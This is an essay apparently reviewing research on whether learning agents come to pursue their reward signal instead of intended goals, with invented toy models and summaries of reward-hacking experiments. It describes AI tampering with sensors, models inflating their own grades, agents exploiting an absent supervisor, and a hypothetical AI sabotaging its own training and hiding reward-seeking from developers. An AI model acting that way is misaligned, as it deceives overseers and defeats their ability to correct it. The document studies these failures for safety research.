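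A learner that always acts on its most probable hypothesis will therefore switch to the signal after the second revision, although it has learned nothing about reward in the meantime. A minority party can win an election in the same way if the majority splits its votes among sixteen similar candidates. The learner wouldn't switch if it had deleted the less probable signal hypothesis before the revisions began, or if one translation were clearly better than the others. The leading world hypothesis stays more probable than the signal as long as it inherits more than about 35% of its predecessor's probability at each revision.

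Suppose a learner averages over all its hypotheses, and a plan scores 1 if it does what the true hypothesis rewards and 0 if it doesn't. Tampering with the signal then has an expected score of 1/9. If the sixteen world hypotheses all require incompatible plans, the best honest plan scores only 1/18, so the learner tampers. If one plan satisfies all sixteen, it scores 8/9 and the learner doesn't tamper. A plan that satisfies just three of the sixteen is enough to prevent tampering, because it scores 3/18 and tampering scores 2/18.

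A compromise can also be a better choice than tampering. Each definition of diamond may have its own borderline material that is easy to make but only just counts under that definition and fails the other fifteen. Ordinary diamonds count under all sixteen. The agent can make less ordinary diamond than borderline material, but doing so is still better than tampering if it can make more than an eighth as much. Incompatible translations should therefore push an averaging learner towards the signal only when there is no reasonable compromise.

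### The signal hypothesis can split too

Treating the signal hypothesis as a single hypothesis gave it an advantage, partly because "the signal" could mean the camera reading, the voltage on a wire or the contents of a memory cell. If its probability is split equally among these three versions, each has a probability of 1/27, and each of the sixteen world hypotheses is 1.5 times as probable as any one of them.

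To predict its rewards in ordinary circumstances, an agent that accepts the signal hypothesis has to know what normally raises the reading. If diamond does, the signal hypothesis contains the concept of diamond too, and the two revisions split it into sixteen versions as well. Each version has a probability of 1/144, and the corresponding world hypothesis is still eight times as probable. A learner that acts on its most probable hypothesis would therefore keep acting on the world hypothesis. For a learner that averages over its hypotheses, tampering still scores 1/9, because it raises the reading under all sixteen versions of the signal hypothesis.

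Later evidence has a similar effect. Suppose new rewards rule out fifteen of the sixteen translations. If the signal hypothesis had stayed whole and predicted these rewards perfectly, the odds would fall to 1:2 for every kind of learner. If it had split in the same way, fifteen of its versions would fail too, and the odds would stay at 8:1. The signal hypothesis can stay whole only if the agent can predict the reading without any concept that the revisions affected, for instance by continuing a pattern in its past readings.

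A Bayesian learner with a fixed set of hypotheses, such as AIXI, never splits a hypothesis. Every translation of "diamond" it could consider has its own weight from the start, and learning can only rule some out or change their weights. Such a learner would respond to the power cut in the chess example and to the result of Cohen's test, but an ontology change alone would not shift its beliefs towards the signal.

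### Recomputing the odds from description length

A learner could instead recompute its probabilities whenever its ontology changes, rather than dividing up the old ones, and give more weight to hypotheses that are shorter to state in the new terms. In another invented example, diamond is a basic kind of thing in the old ontology, so "reward tracks diamond" takes 3 bits to state, while "reward tracks the number in the register" takes 6. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the odds are 2^(6−3) = 8:1 for the world hypothesis.

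Then the agent adopts an ontology of quantum fields, in which it needs 12 bits to describe diamond. If the register still takes 6 bits, the odds of the diamond hypothesis against the signal hypothesis become 2^(6−12) = 1:64. The agent has switched to strongly favouring the signal hypothesis without receiving any new rewards.

A revision can also move the odds towards the world hypothesis. If a better theory of materials shortened the description of diamond from 3 bits to 1, the odds would rise from 8:1 to 32:1. If the operators moved the agent to a machine that spreads its reward over many chips, the signal hypothesis might grow from 6 bits to 12. With diamond still at 3 bits, the odds would be 512:1. A learner like this drifts towards the signal only if revisions tend to lengthen descriptions of the world more than descriptions of its input.

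That may well be true of diamond in a theory of quantum fields. But an agent that often has to predict how diamonds behave will probably keep a short name for them in its new model, and it can then use that name to express the hypothesis "reward tracks diamond". The hypotheses most at risk are about things the designers care about but the agent rarely needs to predict.

Such a shift might not last, since the next revision could reverse it. But while an agent favours the signal, it has more reason to try controlling its input, and if it succeeds, it has in effect run Cohen's test. It then observes a reward that contradicts the simple world hypothesis, and no later revision of its world model will erase that observation. A revision could therefore have a lasting effect on a learner's beliefs by prompting an experiment.

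### Preparing for the worst

Cohen says he has designed an agent for which the second assumption fails, because it doesn't seek information in the usual way. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes this agent. It takes its hypotheses in order, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then rates each plan by its lowest value under any of these hypotheses, and chooses the plan with the highest rating.

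Suppose β is 0.95 and the odds are 8:1 for the world hypothesis. The world hypothesis then has a probability of only 0.89, which is less than β, so the agent must also consider the signal hypothesis. Tampering would earn nothing if the world hypothesis were true, so its worst case is 0. Honest work earns 0.6 per cycle under both hypotheses. A test with the paper would, at worst, waste a cycle and leave the agent's plan unchanged. The agent therefore works honestly and leaves the camera alone.

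An agent this cautious might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. The agent always defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of 0, and sometimes defers if the mentor seems likely to do much better. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

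Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as someone covering the camera. For any such event, there is a "doomsday" hypothesis that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No observation can distinguish the two before the event, so the doomsday hypothesis keeps a constant fraction c of the true hypothesis's probability. If β is high enough for the agent to take the doomsday hypothesis into account, the worst-case reward after causing the event is 0. They prove that the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial probability of the true hypothesis. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this bound falls to 1% only when β reaches 0.99999.

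In the diamond example, this agent copes fairly well with an ontology change. After two revisions, with β at 0.95, it considers the signal hypothesis and all sixteen world hypotheses. If one plan does reasonably well on all of them, the agent can follow that plan. If the world hypotheses require incompatible plans, every plan has a worst case of 0, and the agent asks its mentor, whereas the averaging learner would have tampered.

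Enough splitting can still lead the agent to ignore the hypothesis its designers had in mind. After a third revision, there are 64 world hypotheses with a probability of 1/72 each. The agent needs only 61 of them to get past 0.95, so it ignores three, which could include the intended one. A much less pessimistic agent, with β at 0.1, considers only the world hypothesis before the revisions and only the signal hypothesis after the second.

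The safety theorem defines events by the agent's actions and percepts, so they don't need to be redefined when the world model changes. But the proof assumes that the set of hypotheses is fixed and includes the true one, and that the initial probabilities never change. An agent that replaced its hypotheses would need a new proof with new values of c and w. That might be possible if the new set met the same conditions, but each replacement would add to the total chance of failure. Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

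### Forbidding suspicious readings

In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent uses rewards as evidence about the true utility function. They show that this alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can manufacture the evidence.

In one example, a chess player has two candidate utility functions. The first has a probability of 2/3 and assigns −1 to a loss, while the second has a probability of 1/3 and assigns 1 to a loss. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. Only the second function allows a reading of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and a neutral position at 0. In general, the unrestricted agent values every action as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

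Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has a prediction of the reading in state s, B(r|s). It also has C(r|s), the probability that the true utility of s is r, given its beliefs about the candidate functions.

```
An action is allowed only if B(r|s) = C(r|s)
for every reward r and every state s it might lead to.

Value of an allowed action:  Σ_{s,u} B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s)
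```

With a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to read 1 after a loss, while C gives 1 a probability of only 1/3. These probabilities don't match, so the rule forbids rigging. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The observed reward doesn't appear in the value of an allowed action, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. The agent can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you learn whether there is any from what you see inside, not from deciding to look.

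They also tried the design in a small simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. One sensor gave the true reward, one reversed the sign of every reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3, the maximum. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state where the sensor read 3. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent with only the accurate sensor.

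Everitt and Hutter don't discuss Cohen's test, but their rule applies to it if the candidate functions include one that values the camera reading. If that function has a probability of 1/9, and the box again shows 0.3 and the paper 0.9, then C gives 0.9 a probability of 1/9. An agent that understands its wiring is certain that it will read 0.9, so the rule forbids the test. But an agent that is unsure about its wiring might also expect 0.9 with a probability of 1/9. The rule would then allow the test, and the result would convince the agent that the camera reading is what matters. Designers could prevent this by excluding every candidate function that depends on the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter consider such a restriction in an appendix.

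An ontology change makes both the restriction and the rule harder to maintain. The rule compares only probabilities of rewards, so its form stays the same, but C depends on utility functions of states, and a new ontology has new states. Designers would have to provide new candidate functions and decide again which parts of a state describe the sensor. Everitt and Hutter list this kind of problem among their open questions.

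They do suggest a way to rebuild part of C. Designers can put the agent in a few situations where they know the sensor is accurate, and work out the probabilities of the candidate functions from the rewards the agent expects there. In the simulation, two well-chosen situations were enough to do this for ten candidate functions. Designers could repeat this after an ontology change if they could tell how the new model represents those situations.

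If the candidate functions didn't change with the world model, the agent would be comparing its new predictions with outdated expectations. Suppose it now predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 for an action that leaves the sensor untouched, while its old candidate functions still imply 0.5. The rule would forbid that action. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action is always allowed, but after a large enough change in ontology there might be none.

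## Would training by reward instil a goal about the signal?

Cohen's agent and Everitt and Hutter's agent use reward as information about what to pursue. In many trained systems, though, only the training process uses the reward. If designers reward a robot whenever it walks up to a diamond, each reward strengthens whatever computation led the robot there. That computation might involve diamonds, shiny objects or the reward itself. For such an agent, the argument about drift needs a reason why training would favour aiming at the signal, and favour it more as the agent's ontology changes.

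### Does training favour whatever predicts reward best?

Some alignment researchers argue that no feedback from training can count against a signal goal, because an accurate model of the process that delivers the rewards will always predict them at least as well as any other explanation. Suppose people try to reward an agent for finding diamonds, but ten of the 1,000 rewards they give are for cubic zirconia. "Reward comes from diamonds" explains 990 of the rewards, while "reward comes when the person presses the button" explains all 1,000. If people made no mistakes, both would explain every reward.

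Critics reply that training by reward doesn't select motives for how well they predict reward. It makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The simplest method of this kind, called policy gradient, changes the agent after each action as follows:

```
change in θ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)
```

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the agent's network, α sets the size of the change to them, and R is the reward that followed. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. The formula includes only actions the agent took. Suppose tampering would bring a hundred times the usual reward, but the agent tries it on average once in a million steps. Over 10,000 steps there is about a 1% chance that it ever tries, and if it doesn't, that reward has no effect on its training. An agent that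 plans could try tampering deliberately, but only if its existing aims gave it a reason to.

The critics' distinction between predicting and acting also weakens the zirconia example. Someone who has seen the button press can explain every reward afterwards, but an agent that wants reward can earn more than one that wants diamonds only if it knows in advance which stones people will mislabel. It can't know this if the mistakes are random, but if people reliably mistake large, clear zirconia for diamonds, it can, and training will then favour it.

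When both aims earn the same reward, the order in which they form may matter. The critics expect the aim at diamonds to form first, since an agent can recognise a diamond long before it understands its own training. By then, the aim at diamonds already earns nearly all the available reward, so training does little to strengthen another. Defenders of the prediction argument doubt that order matters so much in very large networks, where each update is small and an example has roughly the same effect whenever it arrives. They allow that this may be truer of language models than of agents trained by reinforcement. The critics also describe an extreme case in which order would clearly matter, where an agent that cares about diamonds learns about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero.

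The prediction argument shows that a goal about the reward signal is hard to remove through training, but it gives much less reason to expect that an agent will acquire one.

### Where the credit goes

Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* how an agent could acquire one. The account concerns agents that plan with a learned world model and a learned estimate of how good each plan is. Byrnes pictures the learning process as a little demon that edits the agent's desires. The demon understands neither the world nor the desires, so it relies on crude rules, roughly like this:

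1. The agent considers a plan, which brings certain concepts in its world model to mind.
2. It carries out the plan and receives a reward.
3. The learning process subtracts the reward the agent expected from the reward it got. The difference is the prediction error.
4. If the error is positive, whatever the agent had in mind becomes more appealing. If the error is negative, it becomes less appealing.

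A child who eats candy and gets an unexpected reward comes to want candy. If the child happened to be thinking about the reward signal in its brain at the time, it could come to want that too. Byrnes therefore thinks a desire for reward is possible. It could be weak (wanting more reward, other things being equal) or strong (wanting nothing else). He expects the weak form at most, because the brain also credits food, friendship and many other things for the rewards it gets.

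How strong a goal about the reward signal becomes depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to what the agent had in mind slightly before the reward, the signal itself arrives too late to get much. The order of learning also matters, under a rule Byrnes calls "finders keepers". For example, a child learns early on that candy predicts certain rewards, and learns years later that certain neural signals predict the same rewards. Because candy already predicts them accurately, the prediction error is zero and the neural signals gain no appeal. Psychologists who study conditioning call this blocking.

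Third, learning may be biased towards simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, which would favour a goal about the signal because a reward reading is about as simple as an input can be. Byrnes admits to being confused about how this bias works in the brain. He suggests that designers with good enough tools could find the reward signal in an agent's world model and fix its appeal at neutral.

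### The button and the wire

Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, and the agent understands that a wire runs from the button to the reward register. If credit assignment works as Byrnes describes, the agent will probably want someone to press the button, and may seize it. That would already count as wireheading in the broad sense. But the agent needn't want to open the wall and short the wire, because it judges that plan by its present desires, and the plan doesn't involve anyone pressing the button. Similarly, people can understand how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it.

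A critic of this account thinks it requires an agent that is clever enough, but not too clever. A very simple agent would enjoy watching videos of the button. A cleverer one would care about the real button, and one only slightly cleverer than that would follow the wire to the register. On this view, learning by reward alone tends towards wireheading, and people mostly resist it because much of the learning happened through evolution, before they were born. Some of it must have, the critic argues, because nobody can learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that kills them the first time.

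But the steps from video to button and from button to wire have different causes. An agent that keeps learning gives up the video because watching it brings no reward. Pressing the real button always brings the reward, so the agent has no similar reason to switch to the wire, even when it is intelligent enough to see that option.

Defenders of the credit account accept that an agent will be drawn to wireheading once it has tried it. For example, if the agent shorts the wire during a repair, it gets an unexpected reward, and shorting wires becomes appealing.

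### When a revision reopens the competition

"Finders keepers" protects an aim only while that aim predicts reward. If an ontology change damages the agent's concept of diamond, rewards for diamonds become surprising again, and the learning process assigns new credit. By then the agent may know about its reward register, which it didn't know about when it first came to want diamonds. Nobody seems to have published this consequence, so the following model is new and its numbers are invented.

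Suppose a plan's appeal is the sum of the weights of the concepts in it. After each reward, the weights of all the concepts involved change by equal amounts until the prediction error is gone. Diamond has a weight of 1, and the register, which the agent learned about later, has 0. The agent then revises its world model and replaces "diamond" with a new concept that inherits only 60% of the old weight. Finding a diamond still brings a reward of 1, but the agent now expects 0.6, so the new diamond concept and the register each gain 0.2. The same process repeats at every later revision, and because the concept of the register never changes, it keeps the weight it gains.

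| Revisions so far | Weight of diamond | Weight of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The argument about drift depends on this kind of pull. The pull exists because the world concept loses something that the signal concept keeps, and it grows with each revision.

But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new concept of diamond inherits 95% of the old weight, the register's weight is only 0.12 after five revisions. If the register gets a tenth of the credit instead of half, because the agent thinks of it too late, its weight is 0.18. If the concept of the register also loses 40% at each revision, the two weights approach one half each and the register never overtakes diamond. And if the agent isn't thinking about its register when it finds diamonds, the register gains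 nothing.

Even a heavy weight on the register doesn't immediately lead to tampering. A plan that is certain to produce a diamond also raises the reading, so it is worth the sum of both weights, which is 1, while tampering is worth only the register's weight. If honest work succeeds only 60% of the time, it is worth 0.6. The agent then works honestly through four revisions and tampers after the fifth, when the register's weight reaches 0.67. The first successful tampering brings a reward of 1 that can be credited only to the register, so repeated tampering raises the register's weight to 1. The two weights now sum to 1.33, which makes honest work worth 0.6 × 1.33, or about 0.8. Tampering is worth 1, so the agent keeps tampering.

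### Protecting a goal before the model changes

An agent that understood this process could try to stop it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) tells a detailed story about training an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner stresses that he made up the details and that many will turn out wrong.

In the story, the AI first learns a concept of diamond from ordinary data. Designers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. This happens before the AI knows anything about its training, so it can't pretend to care about diamonds to protect some other aim. Its world model keeps improving, but each reward reinforces the concept of diamond, because that concept guided the AI to the reward. Turner thinks this gives the concept "job security" against stranger concepts that might otherwise replace it. In the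 invented model above, each new version would then inherit nearly all of the old weight.

Eventually the AI understands its training well enough to foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds and so produce fewer. It starts testing updates on copies of itself. It discards changes it can't interpret and returns to an earlier version if its values have shifted.

Byrnes likewise expects that an agent that knows about the process editing its desires will sabotage that process by default, unless it has come to approve of it. People object to some changes in their desires but not others. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind a lot if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

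An agent that wanted a high reading would have the same reason to protect its goal as an agent with a goal about the world. The result depends on which goal the agent has when it becomes able to protect one, and the early revisions to its world model come before that. Turner lists this among his open questions. The AI he describes might think of itself as a robot with a body and then discover that it runs on a server farm, and it isn't obvious what being "near" a diamond would mean to it then.

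A commenter on the story says that Turner's plan is effectively a claim about ontological shifts, and thinks it's too good to be true that the quirks of ordinary training are exactly what alignment needs. Turner answers that this doesn't show the plan would fail, because effective learning methods may have convenient properties, especially if some people have good values because of similar properties in the way they learn.

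Protecting a goal too early has a drawback, because further training can correct a bad rebinding. Suppose a revision leads the AI to count cubic zirconia as diamond. The designers withhold the reward when it brings them zirconia, so the prediction error is negative and the AI comes to value zirconia less. An AI that had already switched off its training would keep the mistake and defend it. Training doesn't correct a goal about the signal in this way, because an agent that wants a high reading and gets one has received the reward it expected. Designers can punish tampering that fails, or that they discover before the agent has full control of the register, but after that they can't use the register to punish it.

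Turner expects his AI to acquire a weak aim at reward alongside its aim at diamonds. This aim forms late, once the AI has a concept of being rewarded for its actions, and leads it to seek a high value at the "historical reward register". If the AI moved to new hardware, an aim defined by the register's history would have to be redirected to the new register. Training can also strengthen the aim by accident. To make the AI want more diamonds, the designers have it choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They give a negative reward for the certain option and a positive reward for the gamble. The gamble yields more diamonds on average but also more reward, and Turner notes that the AI may learn to care about either.

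### Reward-seekers and their relatives

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a different reason to expect signal goals, one that doesn't depend on where credit goes after each reward. It starts from the fact that training selects some patterns of thought over others. A pattern is fit if it ends up influencing what the deployed AI does. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection. One kind is the reward-seeker, which wants high reward in the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.

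Two features make fitness-seeking motives likely. They are simple, since a single goal applies in every training task and training can reinforce it everywhere. They also involve no unnecessary reasoning. A schemer, an AI that performs well in training only because this serves some long-term goal of its own, has to keep checking whether performing well is still the best strategy. During training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes the AI's behaviour and may disappear, leaving an AI that just wants to perform well. Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking far from certain, and notes that a mix of narrower motives could perform equally well.

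Nor does the argument single out reward. An AI might care about the return on each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

```
G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …
```

Here γ is a number no greater than 1. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and γ is 1, as is common for language models, every action's return equals the episode's reward. Training then can't distinguish an AI that cares about the return from one that cares about the episode's reward. The two goals differ if rewards also arrive during the episode. If the first action brings a reward of 5 and the second brings 1, an AI that chooses its second action for that action's return doesn't care about the 5, which still counts towards the episode's reward. An AI might also want influence over what the deployed system does, and be willing to give up reward to get it.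 So "the signal" could again refer to any of several goals that lead to the same behaviour in ordinary training.

The two features would favour fitness-seekers just as much if an AI's ontology never changed during training. Redwood Research brings in the world model only to ask what a reward-seeker would do if its world model didn't include "reward on the current episode". That could easily happen after deployment, when training may have stopped and no reward arrives. A deployed AI that receives no reward is a counterexample to the first step of the argument about drift, which relies on the reward signal continuing whatever else changes.

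Redwood Research considers the answer ambiguous. The AI might always act on the chance, however small, that it is still in training. This would give it an advantage during training over an AI that slacked off whenever it wrongly believed it had been deployed. But the advantage may be slight, and an AI without this habit would follow its other motives once it was confident that nobody would retrain it.

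### Reward as evidence about one's values

People receive something like a reward signal all their lives, and most don't make that signal their goal. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) suggest that people treat reward as evidence about what they value. Someone who says "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it" is reporting that a disappointing experience corrected their belief about what they value.

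Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust and likes the idea of eating them less. Hearing that the dish is healthy raises its value again without any reward, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That aversion would have caused the disgust whatever the person's values were, so the disgust is weak evidence about those values and the person partly discounts it, which statisticians call explaining away.

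In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell say that this way of learning avoids wireheading and that Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is an idealised version of it. If half of a television picture suddenly turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is broken, not that half of the object on screen has become a blue square. Similarly, people can treat a drug's rush as a sign that something is interfering with their reward.

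Suppose a drug causes a rush if it serves a person's values or if it acts directly on their reward system. The two are independent, and each has an invented probability of 10%. After feeling the rush, the person should think there is about a 53% chance (0.1/0.19) that the drug serves their values. If they then learn that it acts directly on the reward system, that probability drops back to 10%. The better world model gives the person less reason to pursue the signal, whereas Cohen's agent could learn the same fact about its wiring and give more weight to the signal hypothesis.

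A commenter objects that some people who try a drug just say it's awesome. Whether people blame the drug or embrace it may depend on how much they like the idea of themselves taking it. If so, "the drug is hacking my reward" describes a decision to resist but doesn't explain it. The commenter also mentions someone whose allergy pill makes them sleepy. They first see the sleepiness as interference, but eventually they give up on their New Year's resolution and just want to go to bed.

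A further difficulty is that, by Wentworth and Lorell's own standard, a device that held someone's reward at its maximum for thirty years would seem to have changed that person's values. They regard a person's values as real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes the person's rewards, and they say the values have changed when the rewards change for a long time, as happens with age or parenthood. One evening's rush is too brief to count as such a change, so it is only interference. Treating reward as evidence can keep a person from switching the device on, but it helps much less if the person has been using it for years.

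The same idea suggests a way to repair a goal about the world after the agent's ontology changes. If its concept "diamond" splits into "carbon lattice" and "sparkling gem", a later reward for a dull industrial diamond is evidence that the goal refers to the lattice. An agent that learns this way can use its reward signal to work out what its goal refers to in the new ontology, so it benefits from still being able to read the signal, even if it doesn't want the signal itself.

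### Getting in and staying in

Training by reward is better at keeping agents at a signal goal than at drawing them to it, and an attractor has to do both. An agent that has taken control of its register keeps receiving the reward that made doing so appealing. The credit mechanism draws in agents whose world goals survive revision badly, while they are still training and have their register in mind, but it would have little effect on an agent that wants teacups in a kitchen. Selection for fitness could draw in agents with many different goals, but without any revision of their world models.

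Further training may also turn a reward-seeker into an agent with a different goal. Redwood Research expects developers to notice most reward-seekers, for example through an "honest test" that offers an AI real control over its own training in an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will then try to remove the motive. If developers keep training against the reward-seeking they find, they may get an AI that wants to stay in use and so avoids being noticed.

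Reflection could have a similar effect. An AI that mostly wants reward now may also care slightly about the distant future. Redwood Research thinks the long-term goal would probably become dominant, since an AI has little reason to pass on a wish for high reward in the current episode. Redwood also considers "reward" a poor guide for an AI with much wider options, such as complete control of the reward process or of the stars. A more capable AI might therefore stop organising its thinking around reward, even if it could still observe its reward signal.

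On this account, the goals that last are long-term ones, and the AI would seek power to achieve them. Seeking power is closer to the attractor in Gillis's essay, keeping as many options open as possible, than to seeking a high reward signal.

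## What do experiments on agents that can alter their own reward show?

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave agents some control over their own reward, or changed what the agents believed about how they were judged. Many of the agents exploited this. That alone doesn't show that they wanted reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward, so an exploit can be a habit. A habit tends to continue after the agent learns that it no longer raises the reward, whereas an agent that aims for reward would switch to whatever raises it now.

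The drift argument also requires that a change in the agent's ontology caused the exploit. If the ontology stayed the same, the cause must be something else, such as how easy the exploit was.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

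| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries (the Selfgrade condition), the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the true score stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Llama's average grade exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade did not raise the reward. Rewarding the grade therefore added only about 0.37 to the gap, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

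A learned habit of giving high grades is enough to explain these results. The training method was a version of policy gradient that subtracts a running average from each reward. If that average is 0.6, a grade of 0.9 strengthens the model's output by 0.3 and a grade of 0.4 weakens it by 0.2, however good the answer was. The update applies to the answer as well as the grade, so a nonsensical summary becomes more likely if a high grade follows it. The prompt was the same in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so the model could not have learned from it that its grade was its reward.

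The tasks and the grading scale didn't change during training, and the experiment didn't involve any revision of the models' ontology. Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy under conditions much like those of the delusion box, and their proof doesn't involve ontology change either.

### A need the agent can reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting how much an agent can gain by tampering makes tampering harmless. The agents were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main task, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned a reward of up to 1. It also had three needs that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors.

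```
D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²
Reward for relief at each step = D before the step − D after it
```

Each need h starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. When the needs grow, D rises and the agent loses reward, which it can regain by relieving them. For example, if all three needs grow from 0 to 0.1, the agent loses 0.03 and can later regain exactly 0.03. The total reward over an episode is the starting D minus the final D, so it can't exceed 0.75.

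Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. An agent could use it and still complete the task. In each of 200 layouts per task, Metoyer found a plan that used the reset once or twice, reached the goal, and earned a total reward of at least 1.46. But only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 runs with the reset learned the task, while all 20 without it did.

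Charging for the reset solved the problem. With one version of the main task, the results were:

| Agent's extra reward | Price per reset | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reset available | 11 of 20 |
| Relief of needs | No reset available | 20 of 20 |
| Relief of needs | 0 | 1 of 20 |
| Relief of needs | 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Relief of needs | 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Relief of needs | 1 | 20 of 20 |

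The failed agents acted almost at random, unlike the rat at its pedal. An agent that chose randomly among its seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the training settings. When needs grew faster, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. They collected more than 90% of the possible relief, but less than half of the total reward that a good plan would have earned. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible and knew how to get it would have reached the goal.

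Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that even random resets keep the needs low, so an agent gets most of the available relief before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards for relief may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before running the experiments, and 9 of them failed. Some concern "farming", in which an agent without a reset repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. Others concern normalisation, which rescales PPO's updates within each batch of experience.

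| Failed hypothesis | What happened |
|---|---|
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep using the reset and don't learn the task | All 20 runs learned it |
| Many runs partly learn the task before they fail | 7 of 77 did |
| Farming also occurs in the second task | No run kept it up |
| Agents farm because they discover farming before they find the goal | Starting them near the goal didn't help: 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 |
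| One formula predicts how much agents farm | Only its prediction about how fast needs grow succeeded |
| Larger bonuses cause more farming unless normalisation is on | No run farmed with normalisation off, whatever the bonus |
| Normalisation makes agents use the reset more often | Every run used it repeatedly either way |
| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once | The test wrongly counted all 10 runs as farming |
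| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They didn't |

The first two failures make it less likely that the agents developed a preference for the reset. Most of the agents never had the skill they seemed to have abandoned, and a small penalty was enough for them to learn it. The experiment shows that an easy source of reward can prevent learning. It doesn't test whether ontology change makes such a source more attractive, because PPO has no separate world model to revise and the agents received the same kinds of observations throughout.

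### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small game worlds from 2017, for language models. In five of them, the agent observes a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

Only one of these five, Tomato Watering, lets the agent tamper with its observations. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. Without training on the game, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. That gap suggests it used the bucket, but a model that understood the bucket and used it to get a high observed reward could have earned about 55. The prompt also didn't explain what earned reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward and hidden score were both 5.0.

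Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other worlds. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it gets a reward each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although completing laps would have earned up to about 50 on both measures. As in Metoyer's experiment, the agents missed a way to get more reward.

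Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. The models were competent enough to find some reward immediately, and training strengthened that behaviour before they had tried anything better. Assigning credit to individual steps didn't help, and neither did asking the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves or making their choices more random.

In Absent Supervisor, an agent can take a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of only about 25. The shortcut did yield more reward, so the result could come from either a habit or a goal.

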